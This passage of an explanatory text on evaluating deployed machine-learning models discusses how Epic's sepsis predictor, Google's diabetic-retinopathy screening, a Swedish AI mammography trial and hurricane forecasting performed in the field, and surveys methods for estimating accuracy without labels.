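Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so these orders predict sepsis very well but are nearly useless for warning doctors about it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of them and order antibiotics, which they also order for 95 of the other 950 patients. A model that flags everyone with an antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, better than anything Epic reported for version 1. But every patient it flags is already getting antibiotics, and it misses the same ten patients the doctors missed. Like a model that relies on chest tubes, it could pass a test at a new hospital.

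*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the real model depended on such information. The study calculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan three times, each time ignoring scores after an earlier point in the stay. The last row includes only scores from before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

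| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the doctors' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model's predictions could therefore often have relied on the doctors' suspicions and still counted as early. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encode a clinician's suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

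Losing that information explains only part of the drop to 0.47. Records also contain less data of every kind early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 when doctors placed their first sepsis-related order and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To check how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps three-fifths of Epic's loss would have happened to any model predicting that early.

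The alerts also often came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 was live. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The PPV was 7.6% counting only sepsis within six hours after an alert, and 31.4% counting sepsis at any time in the stay, including before the alert.

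### What Epic's labels measured

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic took its training labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of American health agencies.

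Singh said of Epic, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues supports his explanation. The study, which like Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. It also differed from Michigan's study in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in AUROC.

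A held-out test at Epic's three health systems could not have revealed either fault, because the held-out records shared both.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it using the *Sepsis-3* clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients, a step usually called *local tuning*. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

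Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched it on. All four had tuned it locally. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers picked the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
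|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. This time the vendor's figure held up, and two sites exceeded it. With the thresholds in the table, however, a score of 30 would have raised an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Tuning gives every site a slightly different model, so scores from different sites are not necessarily comparable, and a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

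The last row needs explaining. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores were erratic in its own tests. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of all cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory to about 54%. They were ill almost as soon as they arrived, so no model could have given much warning, but a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" would probably assume the figure includes them.

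Version 1 was still running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site and threshold. The reason is unclear from this comparison, because version 2 used a different algorithm, was tuned to each hospital, and was trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used for testing.

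Version 2 also passed the test that version 1 had failed. When Wong and colleagues ignored all scores after the doctors' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and antibiotics. The alerts may have prompted some of those orders, in which case the model would have influenced the sepsis labels used to evaluate it. But the researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

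A study at Mass General Brigham in Boston avoids this problem because the doctors never saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally tuned version 2 on 198,494 encounters and got an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. They found no loss in performance for that definition when they stopped the evaluation at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. They conclude that there was no significant loss before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75. The drop may partly reflect a change in which patients the analysis included, because average precision also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38.

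### One score per patient or one every 15 minutes

The AUROCs above use *patient-level* scoring, which treats each hospital stay as a single case, usually represented by the patient's highest score before sepsis began. It checks whether the model ever flagged the right people. *Prediction-level* scoring treats every 15-minute score as a separate forecast and checks whether sepsis followed within a set time.

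Patient-level and prediction-level results can differ sharply for the same patient. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold eight hours after arrival and stays above it until sepsis begins at the end of the third day. At patient level, that counts as one correct flag. At prediction level with a four-hour horizon, the model has made 256 forecasts of sepsis and only the last 16 were right, so the PPV for this patient is about 6%.

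Wong and colleagues did both calculations. With the thresholds from the table above and a four-hour horizon, the prediction-level results were:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| PPV | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Scores above the threshold per correct one | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Nobody would investigate 69 alerts to find one case, because hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first. The prediction-level figures also count a warning as false if sepsis begins after the prediction horizon. If the horizon is the rest of the stay, the number of high scores per correct one falls to between four and eight. But a nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to become septic soon, and 2% to 4% is a better estimate of that than the 13% to 26% in the earlier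 table.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger difference at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2, used without local tuning, had an AUROC of 0.86 at patient level and 0.62 at prediction level, with PPVs of 14.5% and 4% respectively. The researchers calculated the prediction-level AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. Pooling all the hours would raise the AUROC of a model that scored everyone higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs. The hourly calculation probably explains some of the gap between their 0.62 and the 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems. The lack of tuning may also contribute, though the model still reached Epic's reported range at patient level.

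They also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, and the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and silencing then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that patient-level scoring overstates a model's performance, because patients without sepsis tend to go home quickly and have little time to trigger a false alarm. In their data, half of these patients left within five hours. Patient-level scoring can also understate performance. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) studied a different sepsis model in Berlin intensive-care units and pointed out that a longer stay produces a higher maximum score by chance alone. When he shortened the stays of patients without sepsis to match the time the other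 patients had spent in intensive care before developing sepsis, the patient-level AUROC rose.

This may have lowered Version 1's measured performance at Michigan. In Kamran and colleagues' data, half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. If the calculation used the highest score from each of those longer stays, the AUROC of 0.62 somewhat understates the model's performance.

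### Epic's other prediction tools

Patel and colleagues also reviewed Epic's other tools. The averages below come from between two and seven studies each.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index (intensive-care transfer or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
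| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

A sixth tool, which predicts death in intensive care, had an AUROC of 0.89 in its only outside study, compared with Epic's 0.90.

The deterioration index is the most useful comparison for the sepsis model. It held up across 15 groups of patients, even though Epic generally trains its tools on data from a small number of hospitals. A lack of training sites therefore can't by itself explain the failure of version 1 of the sepsis model, though people often blame it. It may have helped the deterioration index that transfers and deaths are clearly recorded with a time, whereas experts still disagree about what counts as sepsis. Its results varied widely around the average, from 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one of the Yale hospitals.

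The shortfall for the end-of-life index is probably exaggerated. Two of its three studies found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, but they covered only cancer patients, whose similar risks make them harder to rank. The third covered older adults in general and found 0.82, which is still well below Epic's figure.

### How much of the drop was distribution shift

The fall from Epic's 0.76–0.83 to Michigan's 0.63 looks like a textbook case of a model failing on new data. But the hospital was only one of several things that changed between the two measurements, and the others can move an AUROC just as far:

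| What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores counted until discharge, or only until sepsis began | Version 1, Michigan patients | 0.87 to 0.62 |
| Definition of sepsis | Version 2, Mass General Brigham patients | 0.94 to 0.85 |
| All patients, or only those admitted from the emergency department | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 to 0.75 |
| One score per patient, or one per prediction | Version 2, Tufts patients, Sepsis-3 | 0.86 to 0.62 |
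| Hospital, from best to worst | Version 1, one hospital network | 0.72 to 0.54 |

Only the last row compares different hospitals, and much of the variation there could come from patients who would be hard for any model to rank, like the brain-injury patients in the previous section. Nobody seems to have published a test of version 1 at a new hospital using Epic's own labels and timing. The closest study used billing-code labels and found no drop. The case is therefore strong evidence that Epic's original test measured the wrong thing, but only weak evidence that the model performed much worse at new hospitals.

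The third row is also a reason for caution about the apparent progress between versions. The 2021 Michigan study included only patients admitted to hospital. The version 2 studies added emergency visits, and at Mass General Brigham 68% of all encounters were people who went home from the emergency department. Most of these people were plainly not septic, so they are easy to rank below the sick patients. When version 1 was tested on the same patients as version 2, it reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems, above the range Epic originally claimed for it. Version 2 is better, but by less than a comparison of 0.63 with 0.82–0.92 suggests.

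These AUROCs don't show whether the alerts help patients, because that depends on how staff respond to them. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues are sceptical of this result. Cull and colleagues' study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. A hospital paying more attention to sepsis will also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody gets better care. A randomized trial could separate the two explanations.

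## Screening and forecasting systems followed into use

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, *diabetic retinopathy*, is a leading cause of blindness, but timely treatment can save a patient's sight. Clinics screen for it by photographing the retina and grading the picture. Google built software to do the grading, and researchers have studied it on archived photographs, in clinics and after years of routine use. Google took part in all of these studies.

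### Archived photographs from Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses, technicians and general eye doctors grade many of the retinal photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared deep-learning software with 13 of these graders, one from each health region. The team came mainly from Google and Thai hospitals. The software found 97% of the images showing at least moderate retinopathy, the usual level for a referral, while the graders found 74%. Its specificity was 96%, against 98% for the graders. Its sensitivity was at least 89% in every region, even though the photographs came from at least six makes of camera.

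These figures cover the 25,326 images that both the software and the local grader rated clear enough to grade. One or both rejected another 4,595, about 15% of the total. The researchers also excluded patients with other retinal diseases that made grading difficult, and acknowledge that both exclusions may have inflated the software's performance.

The labelling method also inflated the software's measured accuracy. Specialists mainly checked images on which the software and the grader disagreed. Where the two agreed, their shared answer counted as correct, so a case that both missed didn't count as a miss. The specialists also checked a random sample of 1,250 agreed images, which the researchers used to estimate what checking every image would have shown. Sensitivity fell to 86% for the software and 61% for the graders. Working back from the published rates suggests that about 300 missed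 cases among some 21,000 images that both had passed, plus about 500 shared false alarms, would explain the change. The software was still more sensitive than the graders, but a programme expecting it to miss 3% of cases should have expected 14%.

### Rejected photographs in the clinic

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google team's observations of and interviews with nurses using eye-screening software at 11 Thai clinics. To protect its accuracy, the software rejects photographs below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and more than a fifth of the images were rejected, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even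 if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

Sensitivity and specificity on gradable images don't measure any of this. The team's remedy was to change the procedure rather than the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists would review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

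A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy during live screening at nine Thai primary care sites, with funding from Google and Rajavithi Hospital. It reports that the deep learning system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Retina specialists who checked each image as a safety measure had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The study excluded people with previously diagnosed severe retinopathy, earlier laser treatment or certain other eye diseases, so it covers new cases in an ordinary screening population rather than everyone with diabetes.

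### An audit after 600,000 patients

By 2025 the software had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 4,537 of them from 45 sites, using one photograph per person. The researchers worked for Google, its sister company Verily, and Aravind Eye Hospital, which ran the screening. They drew random samples about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 and had three American ophthalmologists grade each photograph. They kept only photographs on which the three reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

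For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The software graded the four cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so it sent every patient with severe disease in the sample to an ophthalmologist. Because the sample had only 146 such patients, that result is still compatible with a true rate of missed referrals of up to about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% rate would mean about 450 people sent home.

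The accuracy figures again leave out rejected photographs. The software rejected 20.9% of all photographs, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% unreadable. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third. The published percentages imply that about 13 of the 146 severe cases were in rejected photographs. Counting those as missed would lower the software's sensitivity to 88%, but would understate the programme's performance, because patients whose photographs were rejected were also referred.

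That safety comes with extra referrals. Adding the refusals to the photographs graded as moderate or worse gives a referral rate of at least 36%, while the ophthalmologists found that level of retinopathy in about 14% of the photographs they could read. A programme's miss rate means little without its referral rate, because a programme that referred everyone would also miss nobody.

This is good evidence that the software works in Tamil Nadu, but its training data already included Indian photographs. More than 130,000 training photographs came from an American screening collection and Indian hospitals combined. Performance can also change as screening continues, because patients with obvious disease leave the programme for treatment. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (2020) followed Thai patients through two rounds and found that cases became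 harder to diagnose. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% to 90.1%.

### From hospital cameras to handheld ones

Another retinal system did much worse when the photographs were taken differently. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed it on hospital photographs, taken with table-mounted cameras after eye drops had widened the patients' pupils. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested the commercial version on photographs from a house-to-house survey in 20 parts of India, where field workers with little training had used handheld cameras and no eye drops. The study team included a researcher from the Singapore institute.

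Across 20,489 eyes, the system had a sensitivity of 72.1% and a specificity of 85.7% for eyes that needed a hospital visit, either because they had at least moderate retinopathy or because the photographs were unreadable. For retinopathy alone, sensitivity was 62.7% and positive predictive value was 29.6%. Similar systems tested on hospital photographs had sensitivities of 90% to 93%.

The system could reject photographs, but it still graded about 35% of the eyes that human graders considered unreadable. Google's software had the opposite problem in Tamil Nadu, where it rejected more photographs than the ophthalmologists did.

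The comparison also put the Singapore system at a disadvantage, because the human graders saw every photograph of an eye while the system, as designed, used only those centred on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. The two sets of human graders agreed only moderately. Results varied widely between sites, and sensitivity for eyes needing a hospital visit reached 94.7% at one of them. Nunez do Rio and colleagues call the overall figures a worst case. The drop doesn't show the effect of the camera alone, because the operators, the setting and the pupils also changed.

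The obvious response is to train on field photographs. Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2023) did this in *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* and reported an AUROC of 0.985. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. No patient was in both training and test data. But all five parts had the same mix of data from the same project, camera model and 20 sites, so the result is an in-distribution score and gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a new region or with a new camera. The researchers could have held out whole sites, as WILDS does with hospitals.

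Pooling also raised the score. The data combined community screening, where 4.7% of eyes had at least moderate retinopathy, with eye clinics, where 88.75% did. As with the pooled pneumonia data, a model could score well by recognizing the source, which alone would give an AUROC of about 0.90. Some of the increase from pooling is legitimate, because the clinic patients had more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Within each source, the model's AUROC was about 0.95, which is a better guide to its screening performance in a single setting.

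Training on field photographs probably helped, but the two studies can't show by how much, because the later one also excluded eyes with unreadable photographs before testing and gave the model two views of each eye instead of one.

### A randomized trial of breast screening

All of these studies compare the software's answers with expert grades, so they don't show whether patients do better when a clinic uses it. A randomized trial can show this because patients are assigned to the new kind of screening at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

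Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, ran such a trial with about 106,000 Swedish women and public and charitable funding. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

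| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and an earlier analysis had found that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. An accuracy test on archived mammograms could show whether the software marks tumours, but not whether radiologists act on the marks or whether cancers are missed when only one radiologist reads a scan. The trial measured the combined result, including cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

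ecancer reports that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial didn't establish that. The 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which was enough to meet the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

The higher detection rate is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. That left it with 65 more cancers overall, although random allocation should give the groups similar numbers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may help some women, but others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these cases.

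The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Its result may not hold under other conditions, and less experienced radiologists might respond differently to the same marks.

### Forecasting storms that have not happened yet

Weather forecasting is an unusually clean test because forecasters make their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, and the outcome arrives within days. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports an average error in storm position of around 100 km for three-day forecasts from 2023 to 2025. The 2023 and 2024 results came from tests on past storms, and the 2025 results included live forecasts.

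DeepMind's model led again on storm tracks in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that its track forecasts for Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific storms up to September 6 beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30% five days ahead. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models did better than both. The model was still ahead on tracks by mid-October, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

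The official forecasters have used DeepMind's output in their forecasts since 2025, as Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Their forecasts are less accurate than DeepMind's partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy to keep successive forecasts steady for people planning evacuations. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 results, is a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center and a co-author of DeepMind's paper, but there is little room for bias because the storms' actual positions are on record.

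Good live results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. In 2025 a rival AI model from the European weather centre was promising on storm tracks, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut this error by a factor of three on the 2025 storms. Those storms were already over, so the correction has not yet been shown to work on new ones.

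### Common features and missing failures

The successful systems had fairly controlled inputs. In Tamil Nadu, staff used three camera models, took up to three photographs of each eye and gave eye drops if none was readable. The Swedish trial used one type of machine. The hurricane model uses global weather data that comes in a consistent form wherever the storm is.

The two medical systems also passed difficult cases to people. Google's software rejected poor photographs, and the Swedish system sent high-risk mammograms to a second radiologist. The hurricane model can't skip difficult storms, but it produces many possible tracks, which show forecasters how uncertain the forecast is. All three systems were checked on real cases after people began using them, and those checks could have revealed a serious decline in performance.

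These features are plausible reasons for the good results, but three successes can't prove that they were the cause. The organizations behind those successes also had money, expertise and large datasets, any of which could have mattered more. The Singapore system could also reject photographs, and it still performed badly.

Published successes are also a selected group. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report on an approved eye-screening product after its release, so almost nothing is publicly known about how its competitors perform in use. If half of all products held up, and developers published 80% of the good results but only 20% of the bad ones, 80% of the published results would be good. The retinal studies show that performance can hold up across hundreds of thousands of patients, but not how often it does.

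Selection is a smaller problem for the other two cases. The Swedish researchers registered their trial publicly, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide, although they are unlikely to have chosen a system that had done poorly in earlier tests. Each season, hurricane forecasts are scored on the same storms and in the same way, so the European model's failure to predict storm strength became public along with DeepMind's success.

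## Estimating field accuracy without labels

Most teams that run a machine-learning system get the inputs immediately but the correct answers late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may come to light only when a customer reports it, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. If a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

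Until labels are available, several methods can estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs. The impossibility theorems show that no such method can work for every possible shift, so each one assumes something about how field data differ from the test data.

### Reading accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest is the model's *confidence*. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence over a batch of field cases estimates its accuracy on them. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. A simple correction is to measure the overconfidence on labelled held-out data and subtract it from the estimate.

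In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) estimate field accuracy with a threshold on the model's confidence. They choose the threshold so that the share of held-out cases above it equals the model's held-out accuracy. Their estimate is the share of field cases above the same threshold.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten held-out cases right:

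| | Held-out cases | Field cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.75, 0.66, 0.55 |
| Average confidence | 88.7% | 82.5% |
| Share above 0.80 | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | Unknown |

The model's average confidence on the field cases is 82.5%, which is the first estimate of field accuracy. The model was overconfident by 8.7 points on the held-out cases, and subtracting that gives a second estimate of 73.8%. The third estimate uses a confidence threshold of 0.80, because eight of the ten held-out cases are above it, matching the held-out accuracy of 80%. Only six of the ten field cases are above that threshold, so the third estimate is 60%. Ten cases are far too few for real use, but the estimates can disagree just as much on ten thousand.

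The threshold method works if there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, both on the held-out data and in the field. The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The subtraction method works if the model is overconfident by the same amount in both places. Nobody can check either condition without field labels. Both methods fail if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, because the model's confidences, and therefore the estimates, don't change.

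Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared these estimates with the true accuracy. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Images | Average confidence | With subtraction | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with 95 artificial alterations | 32.6 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Skin lesions from seven other collections | 20.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 |

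The researchers had deliberately trained the CIFAR-10 network on unbalanced data, with up to 100 times as many images of one class as of another, which probably made its confidence less reliable than usual. The threshold did best on both tasks, but an average error of 8 points on real skin images is larger than many accuracy losses a clinic would want to detect.

### Agreement between models

When held-out and field accuracy follow a line, a team needs the line's slope and intercept to estimate field accuracy. Baek and colleagues estimate both from unlabelled data by measuring how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. When the accuracies of neural networks follow a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks follow nearly the same line, again on the probit scale.

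A team can run several networks on the held-out and field data, plot each pair's field agreement against its held-out agreement on probit-scaled axes, and fit a line. For example, a pair that agrees on 90% of held-out cases should agree on 81.5% of field cases if the line has a slope of 0.7 and no offset, but on only 61% if the slope is 1 and the offset is −1. The team can then estimate a network's field accuracy by putting its held-out accuracy into the same line.

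Baek and colleagues also found that when agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either, which gives a team some warning that the method won't work. But the pattern seems to hold only for neural networks, and the method needs several of them, while a hospital usually buys one product. The method also fails if the networks share a fault. If they all rely on chest tubes, they will agree on the wrong answer for an untreated patient, classifying the lung as healthy.

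### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

Accuracy is not very informative when a disease is rare, so Li and colleagues extended the confidence methods to other measures. They count each probability as a fraction of an ill patient. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and gives them an average probability of illness of 60%, while the other 900 average 2%. The expected number of ill patients is 60 among those flagged and 18 among the rest. The estimated PPV is therefore 60%, and the estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%.

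These figures depend heavily on calibration. If the unflagged patients' true average risk is 4% instead of 2%, the model has missed 36 ill patients and its sensitivity is 62.5%, more than 14 points below the estimate.

Networks trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the probabilities separately for each class, until the estimated sensitivity or PPV matches the known value on held-out data. They then average the results of several such methods. The average errors, in points, were:

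| Task | Shift | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | Artificial | 2.8 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| Skin lesions | Real | 3.9 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| Heart scans | Artificial | – | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Heart scans | Real | – | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Prostate scans | Artificial | – | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Prostate scans | Real | – | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Brain lesion scans | Artificial | – | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Brain lesion scans | Real | – | 29.3 | 7.9 |

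For the scans, the model labels every point in the image, and almost all points are background. Accuracy is therefore always close to 100%, so the table leaves it out.

The method estimated accuracy on skin lesions to within 4 points on average, but its estimates of sensitivity, averaged over lesion types, were off by 23 points. A clinic could therefore have a good estimate of the model's overall accuracy while its estimate of how many melanomas the model misses was nearly useless.

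When the researchers artificially distorted the original brain scans in 83 ways, the sensitivity estimate was off by 2.8 points, but on scans from 12 other scanners it was off by 29.3 points. A developer who had checked the estimator only on distorted images would have trusted it far too much. The heart and prostate results held up on real scanners, but nothing in the results on distorted images distinguished the brain scans from the other two.

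Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in equipment. They advise users to check that the patients are comparable and that doctors label cases the same way, which often won't be true at a new hospital. If the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed, they recommend labelling a small local sample.

### Testing for an unacceptable drop

A buyer may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. It computes 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two answers. A formula fitted on labelled held-out cases uses these signals to predict whether an answer is right. The method then compares the average predicted correctness on the test data with that on the user's data.

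The test assumes that accuracy has fallen too far unless the user's data provide enough evidence otherwise. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a small sample tends to produce an inconclusive result instead of a false pass.

Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 tests on satellite images from WILDS, with the margin set at zero. The filter never passed the model in the roughly 8,400 tests where true accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's data. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, the filter passed the model over 80% of the time. These are good results, but the tests reused the same 46 batches of user images and three trained networks, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials.

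The guaranteed limit on false passes also depends on calibration in the field. Suppose the acceptable margin is 5 points. The formula estimates accuracy at 82% on the test data and 78% on the user's data, but the true figures are 80% and 70%. The estimated drop of 4 points would pass, although the true drop is 10. More unlabelled data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

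Pouget and colleagues suggest periodically labelling a small sample of the user's data to measure this error and adjust the margin. In the example, the estimate is 2 points too high on the test data and 8 points too high on the user's data, so the margin becomes 5 + 2 − 8 = −1. The model now passes only if its estimated accuracy is at least 1 point higher on the user's data than on the test data. The team can count the mistakes in the labelled batch directly, so the adjustment is useful for later batches, provided the error stays the same.

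### Why changed inputs don't show changed accuracy

Many teams instead monitor *drift*, meaning any change in the distribution of the inputs, and raise an alarm when a statistical test detects it. Such tests can be too sensitive. With 100,000 old cases and 100,000 new ones, a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation in one measurement is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That shift may not reduce accuracy, because the model may hardly use that measurement or the new cases may be easier than the old ones.

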